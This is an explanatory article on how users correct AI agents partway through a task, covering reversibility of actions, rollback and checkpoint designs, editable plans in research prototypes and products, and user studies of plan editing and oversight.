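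On some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a new user message also removes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the provider has to reprocess the messages that came after that reasoning. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning, so the cache stays valid.

### Does the provider charge for a response the user cancels?

The cost of an interruption depends on the provider, according to *Streaming* by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. If an application closes the connection while a response is streaming, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek immediately stop processing and billing. Google, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service keep processing and charge the customer for the complete response.

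The providers' own pages are less precise. According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, the company still charges for a request if the customer's software disconnects partway through. This fits OpenRouter's list if the charge covers only what the model wrote before the disconnection, but the page doesn't give the amount. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Do I get charged for generated tokens if client disconnects*, a reply confirmed that customers pay for all the tokens the model has already generated. Someone then asked whether they would also pay for an endless run of blank lines after cutting off the stream, and got no clear answer.

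Closing the connection doesn't always stop the model either. OpenAI's *Background mode* describes responses that keep running on the company's servers if the connection drops, which helps when a laptop loses its signal.

The token cost is small either way. Stopping a model 2,000 tokens into a 10,000-token response costs 4 cents at Opus 5.5's prices if the user is billed for the partial response, or 20 cents if billed for the whole one. By comparison, the unwanted email in the earlier example took 40 minutes of people's time. Users have little reason to let an agent continue in the wrong direction to avoid wasting tokens.

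### Which actions can an agent take back?

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into two parts. One is its context, meaning the conversation and what the agent has learned, which can always return to an earlier point if the harness deletes the later text. The other is the state of the outside world, which can be restored only in part. They sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

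| Class | Definition | Dinner example | Cost if it conflicts with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing | Reading the calendars | None |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Saving a draft, which the agent can delete | Usually small |
| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an invitation, then a correction | Always something |
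| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it is prohibitively expensive | Paying a non-refundable deposit | The new request cannot be fully met |

"Idempotent" is a slightly misleading name, because the paper's examples are all actions that only read information. In computing, the word normally describes an action that has the same effect whether you do it once or several times. Setting a meeting's location to "garden" is idempotent in that sense, even though it changes something.

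An action's class isn't always obvious. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a similar five-level scale and apply it to 536 tools that agents can use. In their draft labels, 62% of the tools are in the lowest level, which includes read-only tools, and 21.5% are in the highest. Only 6% are in the level that guarantees exact restoration.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for that promise. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the change. Sending content to outsiders therefore belongs in the highest level, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

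Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable. That makes sense for an invitation, because a correction repairs most of the harm, but much less sense for an email that sends everyone's salaries to the wrong people. The class depends on the message's contents and recipients, so a product can't assign a single class to every email an agent sends.

People can also disagree about the labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than the draft did.

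### How far back should the agent go?

When a correction arrives, the agent has to decide how much of its work to keep. Zhai and colleagues define the cost of adapting as:

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of abandoned work

Compensation covers the actions needed to repair the outside world, and abandoned work covers the finished steps the agent discards. The formula works with any unit whose amounts can be added together, such as minutes or money.

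Their earliest-conflict rule works as follows:

1. The system goes through the completed actions in order. A language model judges whether each compensable or irreversible action still fits the request after the correction.
2. At the first conflict, the system stops searching and chooses the point just before that action.
3. It undoes every reversible action after that point and compensates for every compensable one. For irreversible actions, it needs some fallback.
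4. It deletes the later part of the conversation, and the agent plans again with the corrected request.

In the dinner run, the agent reads the calendars in step 1, drafts the invitation in step 2, emails it in step 3 and books the restaurant in step 4. The table shows what the rule does if the user asks for an outdoor event at each of three points in the run.

| When the user speaks up | Earliest conflict | Steps discarded | Compensations | Steps a restart would discard |
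|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:05, before the email | None | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1:15, after the email has gone out | Step 3 | 1 | 1: a correction to the team | 3 |
| 2:10, after the booking | Step 3 | 2 | 2: a correction and a cancellation | 4 |

The second row assumes that the harness delivers the message at 1:30, before the agent starts on the booking. A restart would need the same compensations, and the agent would also have to delete the draft and read the calendars again.

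In all three cases, the rule keeps the draft of an indoor invitation, because it checks for conflicts only among actions that can't be exactly undone. The agent still has to rewrite the draft, but the formula doesn't count that work, so a cost of zero at 1:05 means only that the agent has nothing to repair outside the conversation.

### Is this really the cheapest way to recover?

Zhai and colleagues sum up their theory by saying that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". Their main proposition is that a compensable action that conflicts with a new request always causes some loss, and that a conflicting irreversible action makes it impossible to meet the request in full. This follows almost directly from their definitions, in which compensable actions have no exact undo and irreversible ones have no remedy.

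The proposition is also slightly stronger than the definitions justify, because an action counts as irreversible even when a remedy exists but is too expensive. For example, an organiser who loses a large deposit could still hold the barbecue if someone paid for both venues.

Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model can't unsend an email. They also argue that these costs don't depend on the agent's planning, but that is true only after the agent has acted. A better planner might have chosen the venue and checked it with the organiser before emailing anyone. Zhai and colleagues themselves recommend putting off irreversible steps.

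Another of their results doesn't follow at all. They calculate the share of an agent's tools that change nothing or have reversible effects, and conclude that, on average, at least the remaining share of its actions will be costly to undo. But agents don't use all their tools equally often. The dinner agent has four tools, two of which can send emails or make bookings. If it reads ten calendars one at a time, writes one draft and sends one email, only one of its 12 actions is costly to undo, while the formula predicts at least six.

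Their theorem about the rollback rule assumes that going back further never reduces the cost of compensation or abandoned work, so the latest point that avoids every conflict costs no more than any earlier one. In the proof, they claim that it is the only point with the lowest cost, but their assumptions allow ties. If discarding one more step adds no cost, going back one step further is just as good. An easy fix is to require every discarded step to add some cost.

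A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares only plans that return to one point and undo everything after it. Suppose that after sending the invitation, the agent had also hired a photographer for Thursday evening. The photographer would suit a barbecue just as well, but the rule would cancel that booking along with the restaurant's. The agent would then have to hire someone again, perhaps after paying a cancellation fee. It could avoid this by keeping the photographer and repairing only the two actions that conflict with the correction.

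The order of repairs can also cause trouble. The published algorithm undoes actions in the order the agent took them. If the agent created a folder and then saved a file in it, the algorithm would try to delete the folder before the file. Systems that treat an agent's work as a database transaction tend to undo the latest action first. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails.

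### Does rolling back produce better results?

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, their own set of simulated tasks. Each task required an agent to plan an event, arrange a trip, or write and publish a report in 12 to 15 steps. The correction contradicted the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and arrived immediately after it, usually at step 9.

The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3. A separate copy of a DeepSeek model scored the outcome from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the corrected request. Each method in the table had 144 runs.

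| Method | Quality | Finished steps discarded | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent the corrected request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Add the correction and continue | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the correction | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Rolling back produced roughly the same quality as restarting and discarded about a fifteenth as many steps. But the timing of the corrections made a large difference almost inevitable, because rolling back usually had to discard only one step, while restarting also discarded the eight before it.

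Zhai and colleagues varied the timing of the correction in another experiment, which used a scripted stand-in instead of a real model. When the correction arrived after the agent had taken all its compensable and irreversible actions, the rollback method still discarded clearly fewer steps than a restart (2.10 versus 7.67), but the difference was less than fourfold.

The count of steps wasted by restarts may also be too high. By the paper's definition, only steps from before the correction should count, but in one run that it describes in detail, a restart that discarded nine such steps was recorded as wasting 17.

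The rollback method discarded fewer steps than a restart but used 17% more tokens, perhaps because the model had to keep rereading the steps it had saved, while a restart began with a short conversation. The totals also include tokens used by the model that scored the results and by the checks for conflicts. They don't show which method would cost more, because reading a cached token on Opus 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as processing it normally.

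The benefit of rolling back also depended on the kind of correction. When the user added a requirement, such as inviting the marketing team as well, continuing scored 3.63 and rolling back scored 3.60. Rolling back also discarded 0.8 steps per run, although the agent in this example only needed to send one more invitation. When the user imposed a limit, such as a maximum budget, rolling back scored 2.72 and continuing scored only 1.92. An agent should therefore continue after most additions and roll back only when a correction contradicts something it has already done.

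Other results in the paper make the overall advantage less certain. Zhai and colleagues also compared the methods at four levels of reversibility by changing which tools the agent had. Rolling back did better than continuing at one level, worse at another and equally well at the other two. These figures don't fit the main table, which gives continuing an overall score of 2.78. Its lowest score at any of the four levels was also 2.78, so the overall score can't be the average of all four. The two tables may draw on different runs, or one may contain an error.

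The method did worse with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:

| Method | Quality with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Give the agent the corrected request from the start | 3.74 |
| Undo everything and restart | 2.48 |
| Ignore the correction | 2.08 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 2.07 |
| Add the correction and continue | 1.88 |

Each method had only 60 runs, so the small differences mean little. But rolling back did no better than ignoring the user, so users can't rely on it to save a task when the model struggles to plan again. Newer models might gain less from rolling back because they usually handle one or two clear revisions without it.

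All the tools in StreamBench were simulated. A real restaurant might refuse a cancellation, and some of the team might read the first invitation but miss the correction. StreamBench shows that the procedure can run and roughly how much work it keeps, but not how well compensation works with real people and businesses.

### What do checkpoints leave out?

Many coding products let users return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's work at an earlier moment. The table compares four of them, based on Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, Anthropic's guide to checkpoints in Claude Code, GitHub's guide to rolling back in Copilot CLI, and *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* from Replit, whose agent builds and hosts apps.

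| Product | When it saves | What it can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Before each request | Affected files and the chat | Effects of terminal commands, network requests, deployments and changes to outside services |
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Files changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Files changed by shell commands, and most edits by subagents, which are helper agents it starts |
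| Copilot CLI | At each prompt | Files that Copilot changed, and the conversation | Files over 10 MB, and all files from a turn that changed more than 500 |
| Replit | At milestones during the work | Files, settings, the conversation and, if the user selects it, the development database | The live database that the app's users rely on |

None of these checkpoints can undo a sent email. Three of the products also save only once per request or prompt. If the agent makes a mistake at step 30 of a turn, returning to the last checkpoint restarts the turn and discards the 29 correct steps before the mistake. Applying the earliest-conflict rule would require a checkpoint at each step boundary, or at least before each action that is hard to undo.

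Restoring an old copy of a file can also destroy someone else's work. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then had a second writer change it. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the second writer's changes. A merge that used the saved copy to reverse only the agent's edit kept the second writer's changes when they were in a separate paragraph. When the two edits overlapped, the merge left the conflict unresolved.

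Users of Copilot CLI can't be sure whether rolling back will keep their manual edits. According to one passage in GitHub's guide, a rollback skips any file that the user has changed since Copilot last wrote to it. But a warning on the same page states that it reverts every later change in the workspace, including manual edits. Until GitHub resolves the contradiction, it is safest to save a separate copy before rolling back.

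By default, a Replit rollback restores the app's files but not its database. This protects recent data, but the older code might not work with a database that the agent has since reorganised.

Rewinding the conversation without correcting the effects of the agent's actions can be worse than doing nothing. If the rewind erases the record of the invitation and the booking, the dinner agent might invite the team twice and leave the restaurant booked.

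*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a related problem with returning an agent to a checkpoint. Developers usually try to make requests to outside services safe to repeat, on the assumption that the repeated request will be identical. But after returning to a checkpoint, an agent rewrites the request and often words it slightly differently, so the service treats it as new and the customer can pay twice. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a rollback, the system would check that record before letting the agent repeat an action.

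Claude Code lets users restore the files while keeping the conversation, which avoids some of this forgetting. The conversation will then describe edits that no longer exist, so the harness or the user should tell the model what has changed.

### How can a designer make corrections cheaper?

The simplest improvement is to reorder the work. The dinner agent could find a date, draft the invitation and look for a venue before it emails anyone or books anything. A correction at 1:15 would then affect only a draft and a search, and there would be no emails to correct or bookings to cancel.

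Waiting also carries a risk, because the only suitable restaurant might fill up. If the restaurant offers free provisional reservations, the agent can hold a table and release it later, which makes a compensable action close to reversible.

An undo period does the same for email. The organiser noticed the mistake about five seconds after the agent sent the invitation. If the email tool had held outgoing messages for 30 seconds, the organiser could have cancelled the invitation before anyone received it. Every email would then arrive 30 seconds later, which hardly matters for an invitation but could matter for a security code. The agent can work on something else during the delay, as long as its next step doesn't assume that the message has arrived.

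For actions that remain hard to undo, the harness should keep a log that survives a rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. For the dinner, the log could contain the list of recipients, the restaurant's booking reference and a note that both actions assumed an indoor event. When the organiser asks for a barbecue, the harness can use those links to find what needs repairing and leave the photographer's booking alone.

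Few systems offer anything like this, and only 27 of the 435 works covered by *Always-On Agents* provide any way to roll back. The research system STRATUS comes closer because, according to *POLAR*, it saves a checkpoint for each small group of actions and uses a separate agent to list what may need to be undone. Even a complete list only helps if outside services allow actions to be reversed. A tool for booking restaurants, for example, should include a way to cancel, and the agent should check the cancellation terms before it books.

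## How can a user change an agent's plan partway through?

A written plan lets a user correct a specific step before the agent carries it out. When the screen lists the steps for the team dinner, the organiser can replace "book a restaurant" with "reserve a picnic area". Without that list, the organiser might type "make it outdoors" into the chat, and the model would have to infer which parts of the task the message affects.

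How well this works depends on the kind of change. Suppose the agent is halfway through emailing the indoor invitation:

| Change | In the dinner example | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a future step | Replace the restaurant booking with a picnic area | The agent carries out the new step when it gets there |
| Replace the current step | Ask people to keep Thursday free instead of inviting them to dinner | The harness stops the email tool, and the agent finds out who already has the invitation |
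| Change the goal | Hold the event outdoors | The agent rechecks every step, including the finished ones |
| Take over a step | The organiser reserves the picnic area themselves | The agent learns the result and skips that step |

Users can easily mistake a change of goal for an edit to one step. If an organiser switches a team dinner to a picnic by replacing only the restaurant booking, the agent will book a picnic area, but the team will still have an invitation to an indoor dinner because no remaining step involves updating it. After each edit, the interface could have the model list any finished steps that conflict with the change, so the user can decide whether to undo them or compensate for their effects.

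### Interactive Speculative Planning: a step from the user while the model is thinking

*Interactive Speculative Planning* (Hua, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to shorten the wait while an agent plans and to let an impatient user help. A fast, less reliable model proposes steps one after another. A slower, better model works out the same steps, treating the fast model's earlier steps as correct instead of waiting for its own answers. Several copies of the slower model can therefore work on different steps at once.

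When the slow model finishes a step, the system compares the two versions. If they match, the system keeps the step and any later work that relies on it. If they differ, it switches to the slow model's version and throws away everything that followed from the wrong step.

In the paper's example, someone has paid a restaurant bill and wants their friends' shares back. The version below has three steps, and the times are invented. The fast model takes two seconds per step, while the slow model takes eight seconds for steps 1 and 3 and 20 seconds for step 2.

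1. After two seconds, the fast model proposes "split the bill". Both models start on step 2, while the first copy of the slow model continues with step 1.
2. After four seconds, the fast model proposes "request money from A". Both models start on step 3, assuming that the first two steps are right.
3. After eight seconds, the slow model also arrives at "split the bill", which settles step 1. The interface now shows the user the fast model's proposal for step 2. It held this back until then, so that the user would not see a step that relied on an unchecked one.

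The user can now wait for the slow model or supply step 2 themselves.

| Who settles step 2 | What happens to the work on step 3 | Plan finished after |
|---|---|---|
| The slow model, with "check A's payment account" at 22 seconds | Discarded | 30 seconds |
| The user, with the same step at 10 seconds | Discarded | 18 seconds |
| The user, with the fast model's step at 10 seconds | Kept | 12 seconds |

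The slow model would need 36 seconds on its own. A user who knows the next step can therefore save time even if their answer makes the later work useless. But the system may discard good work. In one of the two sets of tests, it kept the fast model's step only if the other version was identical, so a user who worded the same step differently could trigger a fresh start. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a different step isn't necessarily wrong.

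Discarding a step from the plan also doesn't undo it. The system carries out each of the fast model's steps before the slow model has checked it, so A would already have received the request for money. Hua and colleagues therefore advise against using the current system where the stakes are high. They suggest running the fast model's actions in an isolated environment or having a person check them first, though the latter would bring back some of the waiting.

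On OpenAGI, a benchmark of tasks such as restoring a damaged image with a series of tools, the two-model system cut the average total time by 20% to 42%, depending on the models and planning methods. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, it cut the time by 19% to 25%. The 42% figure is the least certain because the slow system in that comparison averaged 183 seconds with a standard deviation of 421 seconds, so a few very long runs may account for much of the saving.

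In six of the seven comparisons, the extra speed raised the average cost of a plan by 38% to 71%. The trip plans also satisfied fewer common-sense requirements, by six or seven percentage points, perhaps because the system accepted near matches between the two models on that benchmark.

These savings came from the two models alone. Hua and colleagues tested interruptions only with simulated users and assumed that all user input was correct. More interruptions made planning faster in the simulation, but it didn't test whether real people would notice a bad step and type a better one within a few seconds. They would have to watch closely, because users can't return to a step once the interface has moved on.

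Later systems resemble different parts of this design. In LivePlan, a stronger model corrects a weaker one, but the user isn't involved. Other systems keep the whole plan on screen, so the user doesn't have to catch each step as it appears.

### How does an edit reach the agent in Magentic-UI?

In Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype, a coordinating model manages several specialised agents, such as one for browsing and one for writing code. Each step of the plan has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user counts as a member of the team, so the coordinator can also assign steps to them.

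Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language for the plan, and the user and the software both read the same text. A plan written as a computer program could include more complicated instructions, but many users wouldn't be able to read or edit it.

Before the work starts, an edit goes straight into the list, and the coordinator prepares an updated plan for the user to accept. Once the work is under way, the route is less direct:

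1. The coordinator keeps track of the current step. In each round, it assesses whether the step is complete and whether the plan still works.
2. The user can pause the run, type a correction or use the agent's browser themselves, then resume with a message.
3. If the coordinator decides that the plan needs to change, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. Otherwise, it continues with the current step or moves on to the next.

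In this loop, the plan changes during a run only if the coordinator decides it should. The agent may therefore continue with the old plan even after a user sends a clear correction.

This may partly explain the results when 12 people tried the system for an hour. They supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether a family should buy annual passes to an aquarium. Many edited the plan before it started, usually to add a personal preference, and four said the system followed plans faithfully. Ten also tried to change the plan during a run, but this worked only sometimes. One complained that the agent had "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

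Four people wanted the interface to let them change a completed step and rerun the task from there, especially when they had been looking elsewhere when the mistake happened. Four wanted the option to correct an action on the spot when the agent asked them to approve or refuse it. Three wanted changes to the plan to be easier to see, and three found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the resulting plan.

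Mozannar and colleagues also ran a larger test with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written guide to each task. With its help, the system's success rate on a set of research questions rose from 30% to 52%. The test doesn't show how much of that gain came from better plans, because the simulated user also helped when the agents got stuck and gave the final answer in 18% of tasks.

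### Cocoa: a plan that is also a document

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside a document editor for scientists. A researcher highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent offers several plans for answering it. The chosen plan becomes a list in the document, which the researcher can edit like any other text. A switch beside each step assigns it to the agent or to the researcher. The agent can run the whole list or pause after each step, and it always stops at any step assigned to the researcher.

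Researchers can also correct a result without changing the plan. If the agent's search returns an irrelevant paper, they can remove it before the next step uses the results. The same feature would let the organiser of the dinner add a new colleague whom the agent had left off the list of team members, without changing the plan to invite everyone.

Editing one step of a plan can make the next one meaningless. Suppose step 1 finds important papers and step 2 looks for similar ones. If a researcher changes step 1 to find prominent authors, step 2 no longer has papers to start from. Cocoa detects this, removes the later steps and writes new ones. When a researcher reruns an earlier step, Cocoa also reruns the rest of the plan with the new result.

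Rerunning steps is safe in Cocoa because its agent searches for papers and writes about them, so repeating a step wastes only time and computing. An agent that sends emails or makes bookings could duplicate them by repeating a step, so its interface should mark which steps are safe to repeat and ask the user before repeating any others.

Sixteen researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface with the same underlying agent, working on questions from their own projects. While completing 86 steps in Cocoa, they edited 28 steps, reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted four. They gave Cocoa a median of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat, and nobody rated the chat higher. The two interfaces did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful people found the results.

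Feng and colleagues showed that people felt more able to direct the agent, but not that they got better answers. The chat used for comparison had no editable plan. A comparison with a plan that users could edit only at the start would show how much editing during the run helps.

Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab, most people had handed nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity about what it could do. Over the week, they kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions, close reading and developing the main idea. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the original part of the project, which they didn't trust the agent with. Participants also sometimes wanted to save steps that Cocoa had replaced, because the old results were still useful. Feng and colleagues suggest letting users branch a plan so they can try a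 new direction without losing the previous one.

### Does involving the user improve the result?

The largest of these experiments, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), found that user intervention can help or hurt, depending on what was wrong in the first place. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or correct each action as it came, some could do both, and some neither.

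The table shows how often the agent reached the right result in three of the tasks and on average across all six.

| Task | No involvement | Edit the plan | Check each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set and change some alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

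The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the software could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. The only fix was to split the step in two. A person who noticed the problem after the agent started could not do this, because the plan could no longer be changed. This is a good argument for letting people edit a plan throughout a run.

The alarm plan was already correct, and people sometimes broke it by changing it. The trip plan was also correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could fix that by checking the agent's choice, but not by editing the plan.

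Half the plans started with the highest possible quality score, so editing could only lower their scores or leave them unchanged. This makes the overall fall in plan quality less surprising. But the alarm task also produced the wrong result more often, so the scoring limit wasn't the only reason for the fall.

The average differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Involvement did not consistently improve people's judgement about when to trust the agent, or significantly change their overall trust in it. It made the work more demanding, and people who edited the plans were less confident in them.

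Plans that looked reasonable misled many users. Among the people who couldn't edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it to produce the right result, although it never did. Few of those who could edit it got the right result, even though they had a button for splitting a step and the instructions had explained that each step could contain only one action. One participant said they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

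He et al. somewhat overstate the problem in other tasks, because they count trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. For example, their plan for repaying a credit card was imperfect, but the agent still got the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so someone who expected the plan to work was usually right.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far behind current models, and participants risked none of their own money. A current agent would probably make fewer mistakes carrying out a correct plan. It might also write more convincing plans, which could make the remaining flaws harder to spot.

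### What can users change in current products?

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both offer a research mode that reads many sources and writes a report. Both let the user edit a plan before the research starts, but OpenAI and Google describe different options once it is running.

| Product | Before the work starts | During the work |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research in ChatGPT | The user can review and edit the plan | The user can interrupt to change the focus or the sources |
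| Deep Research in Gemini | The user can edit the plan, then presses "Start research" | Google describes no way to change the plan |
| Longer answers in ChatGPT | The model outlines its approach | The user can add instructions or change direction |

According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, people can follow the research as it runs and interrupt at any time. OpenAI's training guide, *Deep research*, recommends interrupting to clarify the request, narrow its scope or add sources. Starting in February 2026, users could edit the plan, according to a release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026).

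Gemini users can change the plan mainly before the research begins, using the "Edit plan" button described in Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. A report then usually takes five to ten minutes, and the user can leave the chat until a notification arrives. Notes on a 2025 conference talk, published by AI Engineer, compare the plan to an analyst explaining an approach before starting work. Users can also see from the extra step that they are asking for something more substantial than an ordinary reply.

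Editing the plan only at the start works well if the user already knows what they want, but less well if they discover it from the first results, as Cocoa's users often did. Someone researching venues for the dinner might realise only after reading about three restaurants that they would prefer a park.

ChatGPT's ordinary answers have also become easier to redirect. In November 2025, OpenAI announced an "Update" button that lets users add information to a long-running request without losing progress, as TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* reported. GPT-5.4 also shows a plan at the start of longer answers to help users redirect them, but OpenAI doesn't describe the plan as something users can edit or must approve. A user who disagrees with the plan sends a message, and the model determines what to change.

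OpenAI doesn't explain in its descriptions whether a correction takes effect at once or after the current search, or whether the visible plan changes to match. It also doesn't explain what happens to material from a source that the user has just removed. The model may already have read that material, so blocking further visits wouldn't be enough to keep it out of the report.

Mistiming a correction matters less here than it would for the dinner, because deep research can read from connected apps but doesn't use them to send or change anything. A late correction may waste some searches, but the user won't have to retract an email.

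### Does the plan on the screen control what the agent does?

A plan is useful for supervision only if the agent follows it, and even a good plan doesn't guarantee that. In He and colleagues' experiment, 235 of 717 runs with a top-rated plan still produced the wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. It rarely chose a different kind of action from the one the plan required.

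Users could therefore tell fairly reliably from the plan what the agent would try to do, but not whether it would get the details right. "Email the team" can be the correct step even if the agent has the wrong list of recipients, so a user who has checked the plan still needs to check the email.

An edited plan can also give false reassurance, because an agent may accept a correction and still leave the old detail in a web form, as one did in the map task described earlier. Showing each finished step beside its result, such as "reserve a picnic area" next to the booking confirmation, would help users notice the mismatch.

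The software around the model, called the harness, can make the plan more binding. If the harness gives the agent one step at a time, the agent never receives a step that the user has deleted. But it might still book a table during a step called "find a venue". To prevent that, the harness could refuse to run the booking tool until the plan reaches a step that calls for it. An outline at the top of an answer doesn't provide this protection, because the model can describe one approach and then take another.

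Strictly enforcing the plan would sometimes prevent useful changes. If the park is closed on Thursday, the dinner agent has to depart from its plan. Two Magentic-UI users were glad when the agent changed course after an error. When an agent does this, it should update the list and mark the changes so that the user doesn't supervise it against the old plan.

### Do people watch less closely after approving a plan?

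According to Mozannar and colleagues, one benefit of planning together is that the user can monitor the agent less closely, because they already know what it plans to do. This could also be a drawback, since someone who has carefully approved a plan may assume that the difficult part is over and miss a mistake the agent makes in carrying it out.

Some participants in the study were happy to let agents run in the background because the system had safeguards. One said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Another noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, but decided to trust it anyway. The study had no comparison group without plans, so neither case shows that approving a plan made participants pay less attention.

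Figures from He and colleagues allow a rough check of whether editing a plan makes people careless later. If it does, people who had edited the plan should have caught fewer of the agent's mistakes during the run. In the trip task, where the mistake appeared only during the run, the success rate was 22% among people who had first been able to edit the plan and 23% among those who had not, which shows no sign of the effect. But these people had to respond to every action before the agent could continue. A user who can approve a plan and then open another tab is much more likely to miss something.

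The safest approach is to treat approval of a plan only as permission to begin, so the agent should still ask before it sends the invitation. If the organiser then changes the event to a barbecue, any approval they gave for the indoor invitation should no longer count. The interface can highlight the changed steps and ask again only about those that are hard to undo, so the user would not have to approve the whole plan twice.
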